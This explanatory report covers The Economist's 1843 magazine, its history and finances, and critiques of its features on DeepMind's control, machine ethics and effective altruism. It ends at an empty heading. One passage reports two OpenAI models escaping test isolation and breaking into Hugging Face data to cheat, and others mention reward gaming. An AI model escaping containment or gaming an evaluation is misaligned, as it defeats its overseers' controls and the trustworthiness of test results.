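# 1843 magazine and its reporting on AI labs and researchers

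## What 1843 is and who reads it

1843 is the long-form narrative magazine of The Economist, the London weekly founded in 1843. It began as a lifestyle magazine called *Intelligent Life*, became 1843 in March 2016 and stopped printing in 2020. Readers now find it mainly as a section of The Economist's website and app. It mostly publishes long reported articles built around people and scenes, on subjects such as politics, business, technology, war, migration and climate.

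1843 occasionally covers artificial intelligence. It ran a cover story on machine ethics in 2017 and an investigation of DeepMind, the British AI company that Google owns, in 2019. In 2022 it published an article on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good and is a major backer of work on AI risk. Two terms help in following these pieces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that does intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

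People disagree about whether AGI would pose a catastrophic danger, and whether anyone could slow its development if it did. In July 2025 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, wrote in her newsletter that many AI pioneers were privately nervous but felt unable to hold back, because the first to reach superintelligence might gain a lead that no rival could close. Sceptics answer that the catastrophic scenarios are speculative and distract from more immediate harms.

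### From lifestyle title to features section

*Intelligent Life* came out once a year, in summer, until September 2007, when The Economist made it a quarterly covering the arts, style, food, wine, cars and travel. It later moved to six issues a year. Rolex, Tiffany, TAG Heuer and Chanel advertised in it, according to Digiday's *The Economist relaunches Intelligent Life as 1843*.

The 2016 relaunch had a commercial purpose. Nick Blunden, the managing director who led it, explained in The Media Leader's *1843* that luxury advertisers loved The Economist's audience but did not want to put "our luxury creative next to a story about war". He offered them the same readers in a different setting. More than 30 advertisers signed up for the launch, and Blunden told Digiday that the first issue had already earned four times the advertising revenue of the last *Intelligent Life*, though he gave no base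 figure. The website opened without a paywall, which made the magazine more dependent on advertising. *Welcome to 1843* (Blunden, 2015), his presentation to advertisers the previous November, priced a single page facing editorial matter at $50,000 and the spread inside the front cover at $100,000.

1843 had room for investigations from the start. Blunden's plan set aside 48 pages for style, travel, culture, design, technology, food and health, and 45 for features. Emma Duncan, the first editor under the new name, had been deputy editor of The Economist and could call on its correspondents abroad. Her launch issue included an investigation into how China's elite compete to get their children into the world's top universities, and a profile of the French politician Marine Le Pen.

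About a year later Duncan, in *Economist's 1843 magazine targets affluent readers with global content*, described her subjects as ranging from infidelity and Balmain's designer to the millions of abandoned children in China. The cover of the February/March 2017 issue showed Nadia Murad, a Yazidi survivor of sexual slavery, with the lawyer Amal Clooney, and The Economist's foreign editor reported on their effort to bring Islamic State to justice for genocide. The magazine was running stories about war again, though it had promised advertisers a rest from them. Luxury brands do not seem to have minded much, since Chanel, Jaguar and Fabergé all joined its advertisers after the launch.

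Readers' habits pushed the magazine further in the same direction. Rosie Blau, a former China correspondent of The Economist, relaunched it again with the April/May 2019 issue, under the tagline "Stories of an extraordinary world". In Mr. Magazine's *1843 Magazine* (2019), an interview with Blau and her publisher, Mark Beard, she said that long reads were always the most popular stories, that short items often did much worse, and that she wanted more long ones. She also preferred to start from a story that interested her editors, because she doubted that readers knew in advance what they wanted. InPublishing's *The Economist Relaunches Lifestyle Magazine 1843* (2019) lists some of the contents of that first issue, including a cover story against the calorie, a piece about having a cigarette with the painter David Hockney, and the DeepMind investigation.

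The magazine stopped printing the following year. Tobitt (2020), in *Economist Group cuts 90 jobs and stops printing 1843 magazine*, reported that 1843 would go digital-only from the August/September issue. Managers had already been discussing the change, and the pandemic brought it forward. The job cuts spared editorial staff. The magazine's content went to The Economist's digital subscribers, which the publisher expected to widen its reach considerably.

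In December 2020, 1843's web page still had lifestyle pieces, including a parenting column and an item on Thanksgiving food. They appeared alongside reporting on covid-19 tracing in northern England and on how Boris Johnson's chief adviser failed to remake the British state with data. By September 2023, 1843 was The Economist's features section, according to *1843 Magazine names Fielding-Smith deputy editor* (Ahmed, 2023). The new deputy editor, Abigail Fielding-Smith, had worked at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

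1843 partly returned to print in July 2025, when The Economist's summer issue carried a supplement of 1843 articles, with pieces on illegal gold-mining and the world's toughest exam. Minton Beddoes promised that the print edition would soon have one 1843 piece a month. It is unclear whether this has happened. Two later accounts of the company's products and plans, The Rebooting's *The Economist’s Ferrari approach* (late 2025) and Tani's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (2026), don't mention a monthly article.

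The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business, described 1843 as "an occasional franchise", which may understate how often it publishes. The magazine's editor said in *The Economist 1843’s remit for life after print* (Tobitt, 2025) that he aimed for one really good long piece a week. 1843 was still publishing in September 2026, when Longreads, a site that recommends long journalism, listed it among the sources of its weekly selection (Longreads, 2026).

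### Owners and money

The Economist Group owns both titles. Its largest shareholder in 2018 was Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, which held 43.4%, according to The Economist's *About us*. In April 2026 Stephen Smith, a Canadian businessman, and his holding company, Smith Financial, bought 26.9% from Lynn Forester de Rothschild, her family and a family foundation (Smith Financial, 2026). No shareholder may own more than half of the company, and independent trustees must approve the choice of The Economist's editor.

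1843 no longer has to support itself through luxury advertising. It is meant to make an Economist subscription more valuable, and its editor told Tobitt that his team is under no pressure to bring in enormous traffic. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, sponsored the 2025 launch of The Economist's video programme, Insider, but that commercial tie does not involve 1843.

### Circulation and readers

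Circulation is the number of copies of an issue that a publisher sells or gives out. For the launch of 1843 Blunden planned 460,000:

| Region | Planned copies per issue, 2016 |
|---|---|
| North America | 242,000 |
| United Kingdom | 100,000 |
| Continental Europe, Middle East and Africa | 75,000 |
| Asia Pacific | 43,000 |

Blunden planned to send 1843 to The Economist's most engaged subscribers, while anyone else could buy it for £6.95 an issue or £24 a year. We can learn little from this plan about demand for 1843 itself. Three years later, Beard still described the audience as mainly people who already read The Economist.

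They were well off. Blunden's presentation gave 53% of readers in the Americas a household net worth of $1m or more, but the underlying survey covered only American readers who earned at least $100,000. The presentation also put the combined wealth of all The Economist's subscribers at "well over $6.0bn" and ranked it above the national wealth of Switzerland. Blunden presumably meant trillions, since $6bn is only $4,000 a head across the 1.5m circulation The Economist reported in 2018. The median subscriber to The Economist was 51 in 2015 and is now 61, according to people who described an internal meeting to Tani.

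Since 1843 has no regular print edition of its own, the current figures are for The Economist. Its print circulation averaged 415,306 copies an issue from July to December 2025, the latest period covered by *The Economist* (2026), a certificate from ABC, which audits British publishers' sales. It had more than 1.25m subscribers across all formats in April 2026. Some insiders told Tani that this total seems to include people who pay only for the podcasts, who may not have access to 1843. The number has probably risen since. Katz (2026), in *The Economist Group’s Operating Profit Jumps 24% as Subscriptions Grow*, reported 8% subscription growth in November, and Fischer (2026), in *The Economist credits video for subscription, revenue surge*, reported that the company attributes the growth to video, not long reads.

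1843's website was free to read in 2016, but the magazine is now behind The Economist's hard paywall. Its newsletter, *The Extraordinary Story*, carries a long read every Sunday, sometimes new and sometimes from the archive. The readership of this newsletter is unknown; The Rebooting's figure of 2.8m subscribers covers all of The Economist's newsletters.

None of these figures measures how many people read a given article. A subscriber counts towards circulation whether or not they open the issue, and a reader who opens it may skip a piece of several thousand words. Several people may also read the same printed copy. Press Gazette (2025) reported an average of 5.3m unique users a month for The Economist's core app in the second half of 2024, several times the number of subscribers, but a unique user need only have opened the app. Measuring an article's readership would require its own page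 views and reading times. For the AI features, we can say only who had the chance to read them. The 2017 and 2019 features went out in print to a mailing list of Economist subscribers, and the 2022 feature appeared after 1843 had given up its print edition.

### How 1843 makes its articles

The most recent editor on record is Jonathan Beckman, whom Tobitt interviewed in April 2025. Some reference works still name Blau, but she has moved to audio. In September 2026 she was a co-host of The Economist's daily podcast, "The Intelligence", on an episode about AI and human extinction, *The end of the world is AI?*.

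Beckman has a staff of about ten, including four editors, a staff writer in America, a photo director and an art director. Economist journalists and freelancers write the rest of the articles. A feature rarely takes less than three months from idea to publication, often four or five, and sometimes more than a year. The magazine spends money on reporting as well as editing. For a story on Ecuador's drug trade, it kept a writer in the country for two weeks with a local fixer. Beckman described his mandate as "to do stuff that will win prizes". Amanda Chicago Lewis won the British Journalism Award for technology journalism in December 2024 for an 1843 piece on a man who negotiates with ransomware gangs.

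Prizes of this kind go to named people, and 1843's writers sign their features, though most of The Economist's writers do not. The Economist's 2018 *About us* page traced this anonymity to Wilson, who wrote nearly all of the first issues and could seem to be many people by not signing them. Anonymity now lets many people write in one voice. Staff debate the leaders, the unsigned editorials that state The Economist's opinion, at weekly meetings open to all its journalists, and colleagues often share or heavily rewrite one another's articles. Exceptions to the custom include special reports, which name their writer in the introduction, and the farewell that a departing editor signs.

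A leader on AI commits The Economist to a position, while a signed feature in 1843 rests on what one reporter saw and heard, and readers can look up that reporter's other work. But Beckman said that 1843's pieces go through round after round of editing, like everything at The Economist. The 2018 page also set out rules for anonymous sources, which are important in reporting on secretive companies. The Economist uses such sources because they can be more informative, and it tries to describe them in enough detail for readers to judge their credibility.

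## The 2019 investigation of who controls DeepMind

In March 2019, Hal Hodson asked in *DeepMind and Google* who would control artificial general intelligence if DeepMind ever built it. DeepMind's founders wanted to keep control, but Google owned the company and paid for its research.

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a video-game designer and then a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build AGI from the start. They raised £2m, of which £1.4m came from Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600m, which gave Thiel and the other early investors a 5,000% return. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He wanted Google's cash and computing power, but also wanted DeepMind to keep running itself.

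### Sources and access

Hodson spoke to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors. Most would not be named because they were not authorized to discuss the company, and the researchers among them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis turned down several interview requests through a spokesperson. DeepMind answered some of Hodson's questions and refused others.

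The people who spoke on the record mostly provided biographical details about Hassabis. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go at Cambridge, described how methodically Hassabis planned his career, and Ben Faulkner, a former operations manager, described his appeal to recruits. Hodson relied largely on anonymous sources for his reporting on who controlled DeepMind, though for its health division he also had official records and a named witness.

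Hodson described the most important of these sources only as "a person familiar with the transaction", without saying whether they worked for DeepMind, Google or an outside adviser.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

According to that person, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drew up the contract, which no journalist had reported before. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. The same source called this a serious concession by Google because it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and most dangerous technology.

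A second source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson named no other members. The main disclosure therefore depends on one anonymous person, who vouched for the contract, its scope and its legal force, and the claim about the founders' seats depends on another. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. It neither confirmed nor denied the contract, saying only that ethical oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

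The existence of an ethics board was already public. Hassabis said in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a Technology Review profile, that the board's members included lawyers and businesspeople and that their names would probably come out "shortly". He said DeepMind was nowhere near anything worrying, so the board was mostly "getting everyone up to speed". Three years later the names were still secret. Hodson added the claim that the board had contractual power over AGI.

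He did not report how many people sat on the board, how it voted, or who would decide that a given system counted as AGI. The last of these matters because, if Google could dispute that a system was AGI, it could also dispute that the board had any say over it. People in the field still disagree about the term. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis rejected the idea that AI had more or less passed AGI already, which the interviewer attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But in August 2026 Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from him and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. If the contract is still in force, the two sides may soon need a definition of AGI.

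### Money and leverage

The agreement, as Hodson's source described it, protected a technology that did not yet exist, but it did not reduce DeepMind's dependence on Google's money. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282m. It spent £200m on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54m for its services. Alphabet could easily afford this, but its finance chief, Ruth Porat, had already reined in other loss-making subsidiaries, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". DeepMind's losses grew to £477m in 2019, on revenue of £266m, according to Analytics India Magazine.

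Some insiders thought that DeepMind oversold its usefulness to its owner. A Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind's work on data centres was public relations, meant to show "some value added within Alphabet". Hodson overstated DeepMind's claim when he wrote that the company said it had cut Google's energy bill by 40%. Its 2016 announcement gave that figure for the energy used for cooling, which is a much smaller amount.

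Hassabis had several ways to resist Google besides the contract. His staff were loyal to him, and Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, sympathised with him. Successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, also brought good publicity. Hodson reported that the founders were close to the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale, and that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100m. One source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years. Hodson doubted that Hassabis would leave in any case, and Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026.

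The other supports have weakened. Page no longer runs Alphabet. Hodson considered the loss of three AI engineers since the start of 2019 worth reporting. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that rivals were poaching aggressively and that some colleagues hoped to get rich by joining a lab before it went public.

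### DeepMind Health

Hodson's best-documented example of Google taking control was DeepMind's health division. Suleyman set it up in February 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams needed sensitive hospital records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. The information commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, later found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data. Suleyman still had agreements with four large NHS hospitals by the end of 2017.

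Google announced its own health division on November 8th 2018, and five days later the news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. Freedom of Information requests showed that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. The company would not say when it had begun discussing the merger, and defended the short notice as in the interests of transparency.

Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. Hodson wrote that this promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that none of its contracts had moved to Google yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It added that making Streams a Google service would not by itself allow Google to use the data for its other products. This doesn't fully answer the charge, because the promise also covered Google's services and Streams was about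 to become one of them.

Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken had resigned from the review panel in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. They said Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it had provided "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

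Bracken and Huppert may both have been right. The panel was free to criticise DeepMind in public, but nothing in Hodson's account suggests it could have stopped the transfer to Google. The Review Agreement would not have stopped it either, because Streams was not AGI. Hodson concluded that the outlying parts of DeepMind were vulnerable and asked whether Google would eventually treat the AGI research the same way.

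### How the struggle for independence ended

DeepMind's managers tried to negotiate more independence from Google, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Google called off the talks in late April 2021. *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), a Journal podcast with Parmy Olson, the reporter who broke the story, said the managers had sought more independence "for years", so the negotiations were probably under way while Hodson was reporting. He did not mention them, and this is the largest gap in his article.

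They also make the Review Agreement look weaker than his source suggested. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. They would have had less need to argue this if they already had a contract that took control of AGI away from Google. Perhaps the contract covered only AGI, and they wanted to protect the rest of the lab too. They may also have doubted that it would bind an owner that had paid for everything. Google thought a non-profit structure made little sense after it had invested so much.

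After the talks failed, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives became responsible for reviewing DeepMind's work. It is unclear what happened to the earlier Ethics Board, or whether the 2014 arrangement still binds Google.

Unlike Hodson, Sebastian Mallaby had access to Hassabis, and spoke with him for more than thirty hours for his 2026 book, *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis knows more than almost anyone about what the two companies agreed in private, but he took part in the negotiations, so his account needs checking against Google's.

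In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The new organisation, Google DeepMind, described itself as a single team led by Hassabis. DeepMind was no longer separate, but Hassabis gained authority over far more of Google's AI. Hodson had written about a founder defending his lab against its owner, and did not consider that the founder might gain power by bringing the lab further into Google.

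Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day in August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

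Hodson ended by suggesting that Hassabis might still create AGI "right under Google's nose but beyond its control". That now looks unlikely. In his August message, Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google", and its models run in products that hundreds of millions of people use.

A dispute over military work has since tested how much influence DeepMind's staff have. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and a group of DeepMind staff in London began trying to form a union. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he had spent months asking senior people to defend the lab's commitment against autonomous weapons, and that nearly all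 of them declined. The staff in Nolan's account tried persuasion, publicity and collective bargaining, and seem to have had no ethics board to appeal to.

One commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says the Pentagon deal broke a condition on which Hassabis had sold the company. Hodson's article doesn't support that claim, because the only condition he described concerned control of AGI. Unless Gemini counts as AGI, Google could sign the deal without breaching the agreement as Hodson's source described it.

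### Games, rewards and the doubts about DeepMind's method

Hodson also asked whether DeepMind could build AGI at all. Much of its research used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a game or simulation and receives a reward when it does well. The program then adjusts its neural network, the layered calculation that picks its actions, so that successful actions become more likely. A single loss makes a bad move only somewhat less likely, which is one reason training takes so many games. Hodson therefore overstated the effect in writing that a program that loses a chess game through a bad move "won't make that mistake again".

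Hassabis liked to show off a program that had taught itself Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a bat to bounce a ball at a wall of blocks. The program learned to send the ball behind the wall, where it would rebound and destroy many blocks. Hodson objected that the program would fail if someone moved the bat even slightly higher, unless it went through thousands more rounds of training. He did not say who had tested this. His point was that real life is full of such small variations, since no two human organs are identical and no two engines need exactly the same tuning.

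His other objection concerned the reward function, which measures how well a program is doing. Breakout has a score, but most things people care about do not. Hodson's example was climate change. The atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide might serve as a score for the planet, and share price as a score for an oil company, but someone would have to reconcile the two, and the people affected want different things. Rewards in the real world also tend to be weak and late. DeepMind was working on the problem of delayed rewards with StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which early decisions have consequences much later.

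Hodson got one detail of this argument wrong when he wrote that much of the work on AlphaGo went into constructing a reward function. The reward in Go is simple, since a player either wins or loses. The hard part was teaching the program to estimate mid-game who was likely to win.

Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told him they doubted DeepMind could reach AGI by these methods. They thought its emphasis on simulations made the reward problem harder to solve. DeepMind kept an internal leaderboard, for example, on which teams competed to master virtual worlds.

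Today's general-purpose systems grew out of language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and not out of games alone. Hodson did not mention language models. Google was slow to see their potential as products, and declared a "code red" in late 2022 after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis still defends the early focus on games. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he called them "the perfect proving ground" for testing ideas in DeepMind's early days, and suggested that AlphaGo may have begun the modern era of AI.

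The Breakout objection applies much less to current models, which can take on tasks they were not specifically trained for. Companies now sell agents that office workers use for jobs with many steps, such as organising files and drafting documents. Part of the objection still holds, because a model can use the information in front of it but does not normally keep learning from experience after its training ends. In the CMSWire interview, Hassabis said that an ideal personal assistant would change the model itself over time, and that this technique "has not been cracked yet".

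Developers have found two ways around the shortage of rewards. The first is to have programs learn reward functions from human feedback, which Hodson noted in his article that DeepMind's programs had begun to do. He worried that waiting for people would sacrifice the speed and scale of computers. In practice, people compare a limited number of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then does the scoring at computer speed. The second way is to train on problems whose answers a computer can check. Software can test whether a program works and verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, which helps to explain why AI has become so good at programming and mathematics.

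Neither method settles what to do about oil companies and the climate, because people disagree about the goal. Hodson also left out the danger that a program may raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. DeepMind was already studying this problem, and Meyer (2017), in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*, had reported on its tests of whether AI systems learn to cheat. Mentioning the danger would have strengthened Hodson's argument, since a badly chosen reward can be worse than a weak one.

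He also underrated DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, giving it a single sentence in his list of the company's publicity successes. Hassabis and Jumper later won a Nobel prize for the project.

### Who repeated the story

Technology websites quickly picked up the article, mostly for its account of the Ethics Board. 9to5Google reported the Review Agreement and the board's control over AGI. Futurism also covered the insiders' technical doubts, and concluded that Hassabis's safeguards might keep AGI in his and his team's hands. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Hodson's source said that the three founders were on the board but did not say that they had a majority.

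When the independence talks collapsed in 2021, Analytics India Magazine repeated the claim that control of any AGI would lie with the board, crediting "an Economist report". Readers could not tell that the information came from 1843 or that it depended on one unnamed person. Analytics India Magazine also dated the board to 2017, although Hassabis was already describing its members in 2016.

The article also spread well beyond the technology press. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* reproduced its opening scene for petroleum engineers. In that scene, a nervous Hassabis tells a conference in San Francisco that he plans to build AGI.

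## Other features on AI and the people worried about it

Two years before Hodson wrote about DeepMind, 1843 put machine ethics on its cover. Simon Parkin's *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2017) described three attempts to make robots behave morally. In 2022 Linda Kinstler wrote about effective altruism, a movement that had shifted from fighting poverty to worrying about AI, and about a young researcher who left it.

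### Three ways to teach a machine morality

Parkin, a British journalist, opened with the legend of the Golem, a man of clay whom a rabbi brought to life to protect the Jews of Prague. The rabbi forgot to disable it for the Sabbath, and it began to kill. Parkin thought the story had become relevant because machines were starting to act on their own. Self-driving cars had already covered millions of miles. Robear, a care robot with the face of a polar-bear cub, could lift a frail patient out of bed, so it was perhaps also strong enough to crush one.

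Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Parkin why it is hard to solve the problem by programming rules into the machine. He said nobody knows how to write "fairness" or "harm" in code, and fixed rules would preserve the values of the people who wrote them. He asked readers to imagine that America's founders had permanently fixed their own values, including their acceptance of slavery. The Spanish-language website Lampadia, which translated the article, introduced it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he devised for his fiction in 1942. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

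Marek Rosa, a Slovak video-game designer, wanted machines to learn values as children do. He put $10m into GoodAI, a company in Prague that places its programs in simulated situations with a digital mentor. A program makes decisions in a simple situation, receives feedback from Rosa's team, then moves to a harder one where it can use what it has learned. Rosa compared this to teaching a child to cross a street before letting it near a motorway. He hoped the programs would acquire basic values that they could apply in unfamiliar situations.

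Parkin noted that people can pick up bad behaviour from a bad teacher, and a learner of this kind can too. The method is also slow and expensive. Parkin did not report any test of what GoodAI's programs had learned, so readers could judge the idea but not the results.

Ron Arkin, a specialist in robot ethics at Georgia Tech, was working on combat robots and had received money from the US Army and the Office of Naval Research. He argued that robot soldiers might behave better than human ones, since they would not rape, loot or burn down a village in anger. Engineers can start with international law and rules of engagement, but they cannot foresee every case. Parkin's example was a house in which an important target is sharing a meal with civilians.

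Arkin's "ethical adaptor" simulates guilt. The robot assesses the damage before and after it fires. Each time an attack does much more damage than predicted, the simulated guilt rises. Past a certain threshold, the robot stops using that weapon, and if the guilt keeps rising, it stops using weapons altogether.

Parkin saw that something has to go wrong before this robot changes its behaviour. An army might accept that in battle, but the public would not accept it in a hospital or on a road. He missed another weakness. The robot's guilt depends on its own forecast, so if it predicted that an attack would kill ten civilians and ten died, its guilt would not rise. Some other part of the system would have to forbid the attack beforehand.

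Mark Riedl, also at Georgia Tech, agreed with Rosa that the answer was to raise robots like children, but said he did not have 20 years to raise one. He used stories as a shortcut, with funding from the American military, Google and Disney. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, wrote simple accounts of everyday events. In one about a restaurant meal, Mary might walk in, wait for a table, take off her coat and order a drink. Riedl's software looked for sentences in different stories that meant much the same thing, and inferred what people usually do and in what order. It could learn that diners order drinks before food without anyone writing that down as a rule.

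Riedl planned to move from manners to morals by using more complicated stories. A program could compare a hundred stories about stealing and not stealing, and connect each choice with its consequences. It could also average the responses of a thousand characters facing roughly the same dilemma to arrive at what most people would call the right thing to do.

His team tested the software by asking people to judge the rules it had learned and the new stories it produced. Most of the rules were common sense. The researchers had not expected the software to conclude that kissing was an important part of a date at the cinema, though in retrospect this did not surprise them. Parkin thought the method seemed to be working remarkably well, but the results he gave were about etiquette, and Riedl said that restaurants rarely pose ethical dilemmas. John Masters made a similar objection in *Artificial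 Intelligence*, a blog post for the software company where he runs marketing. He saw little difference between learning how people behave in restaurants and learning what an accounts department does at the end of the financial year. He thought "right" and "wrong" here meant only "correct" and "incorrect".

Stories can also teach the wrong lesson, for instance if someone trained a program only on tales in which the villains win. Riedl answered that one person could hardly corrupt a program that read every story. That may guard against sabotage, but the program could still learn a mistake that most of the stories share. Marcus's point about slavery applies here too, because a program that averaged the stories of a slave-owning society might well have learned that slavery was normal.

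### Freedom and moral standards

Rosalind Picard, who leads research at MIT on computers and emotion, told Parkin, "The greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards." MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong*, a short notice about the article, contains little more than this quote. Parkin did not quote her reasons, but they are easy to infer. Designers can check everything a machine does in advance if it does only a few things, but a machine that drives on public roads will have to choose what to do in situations they never thought of.

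People can also limit the machine's freedom. The US Army's armed robots could find a target and aim at it, Parkin wrote, but could not fire without human supervision. Such limits can fail, however. The Economist (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had escaped onto the internet from supposedly secure isolation during a test of their hacking skills. They broke into data belonging to Hugging Face, a startup that hosts machine-learning tools, to find information that would help them cheat. Once OpenAI's barriers had failed, the models' training did not stop them from cheating.

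Developers now combine several of the ideas in Parkin's article, on a much larger scale. Language models learn from text that includes stories, as in Riedl's work, and from people's ratings of their answers, which resemble the feedback Rosa's team provided. Some companies also write down the principles they want a model to follow and train it on them. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. This is a return to written rules, but the model has to interpret them, so Marcus's question of what "harm" means comes up again. De Kai, an AI researcher who wrote about Asimov's laws for The MIT Press Reader in December 2025, also thought simple rules were inadequate for a world full of contradictions and biases.

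Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, told The Economist in 2026 that the leading developers should give their models a love of truth and a desire for humanity to prosper, and should vet one another's work. His proposal doesn't specify how to train models to have these values or who decides what prospering means.

Parkin ended by suggesting that if machines take on human values and seem to have emotions, people may have to reconsider how they treat them, a question none of these methods addresses.

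### How effective altruists came to worry about AI

Linda Kinstler (2022), in *The good delusion*, wrote about people who came to worry about AI through moral philosophy. Effective altruists give their money or careers to whatever they calculate will do the most good, and they count every life equally, wherever and whenever a person lives. Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched the movement in 2009 with Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate at least 10% of their income. Two years later they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism to bring the movement's activities together.

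MacAskill compared good causes using a measure from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year in pain as less. He reckoned that a doctor in an African hospital might contribute 300 QALYs a year, but could save considerably more lives by opening a lucrative practice in Britain and donating the proceeds. Effective altruists call this "earning to give".

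AI became a priority once the calculation included people not yet born. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, argued in a 2005 talk that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe within a generation by 1% would be worth 60m lives, or about 1% of everyone then alive. If humanity spread to other galaxies over the next 100m years, he said, the same cut would be worth 10<sup>32</sup> lives. No malaria charity could save that many. Someone who accepts this calculation and believes that advanced AI could destroy humanity has a strong reason to work on AI first.

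MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future should be one of the priorities of our time. Strong longtermists go further and hold that our duties to people alive today are insignificant compared with our duties to everyone who might live later. MacAskill told Kinstler he was much less sure about the strong version. Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote a paper on it with him, still gave her own money to global-health charities.

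These ideas changed the advice young people received. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, put AI and biological catastrophes among its highest priorities, and downgraded climate change, factory farming and health care in poor countries. Global health and poverty still received the most money in 2022, but their share was falling.

Ben Chugg, a mathematician who had joined the movement to fight poverty, thought the sums were arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill published their paper in 2019, and in 2021 they cut its estimate of the future population by several orders of magnitude. A longtermist can reply that the smaller number is still enormous, so the conclusion stands. Chugg objected that if any number supports the conclusion, no evidence about the number can count against the argument.

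Kinstler was weaker on AI itself. She called work on it speculative and accused the philosophers of conjuring "imaginary crises", but did not examine the technical reasons for thinking that advanced AI might be dangerous. Her article told readers more about the movement's calculations and its members' behaviour than about whether the movement was right about AI.

### Carla Zoe Cremer's break with the movement

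Kinstler built much of the article around Carla Zoe Cremer, who grew up on a farm near Marburg, Germany. In 2017 the magazine *Stern* profiled her, at 22, as a convert who had once sold fair-trade coffee for charity and now wanted to help more effectively. She pledged a tenth of her income and became a public face of the movement in Germany. The following year Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency firm run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, flew her to Oxford to interview for a trading job. She spent the day trading and wondered why nobody asked her about herself.

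Cremer went back to her studies instead and later joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where she worked on AI and existential risk. By 2019 she worried that secrecy and deference to leaders would lead to groupthink. Many of her friends in the movement agreed, but most would not say so publicly. In July 2020 she raised the problem as gently as she could in a post on the movement's forum. It became one of the year's most-read posts, but she saw no change. By then she had stopped calling herself an effective altruist.

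In December 2021 she and Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, published a paper calling for the field to become more democratic and transparent. They said that letting a handful of rich donors and their advisers direct it was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". They revised the paper 28 times and showed it to more than 20 readers. People warned the pair that they and their institutions might lose funding over it, and advised them not to publish.

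MacAskill then offered to talk. Cremer asked for better protection for whistleblowers and more openness about funding and conference invitations. MacAskill said he wanted to support more critical work, and the movement later held a contest for criticism. Cremer felt that she had achieved little and that MacAskill thought the system for raising and distributing money was already rigorous enough. He disputed this and told Kinstler that he favoured a wider range of donors.

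The warnings about funding do not seem to have come true for Cremer. When Kinstler wrote the article, the Future of Humanity Institute was helping to pay for Cremer's doctorate.

### The evidence of central control

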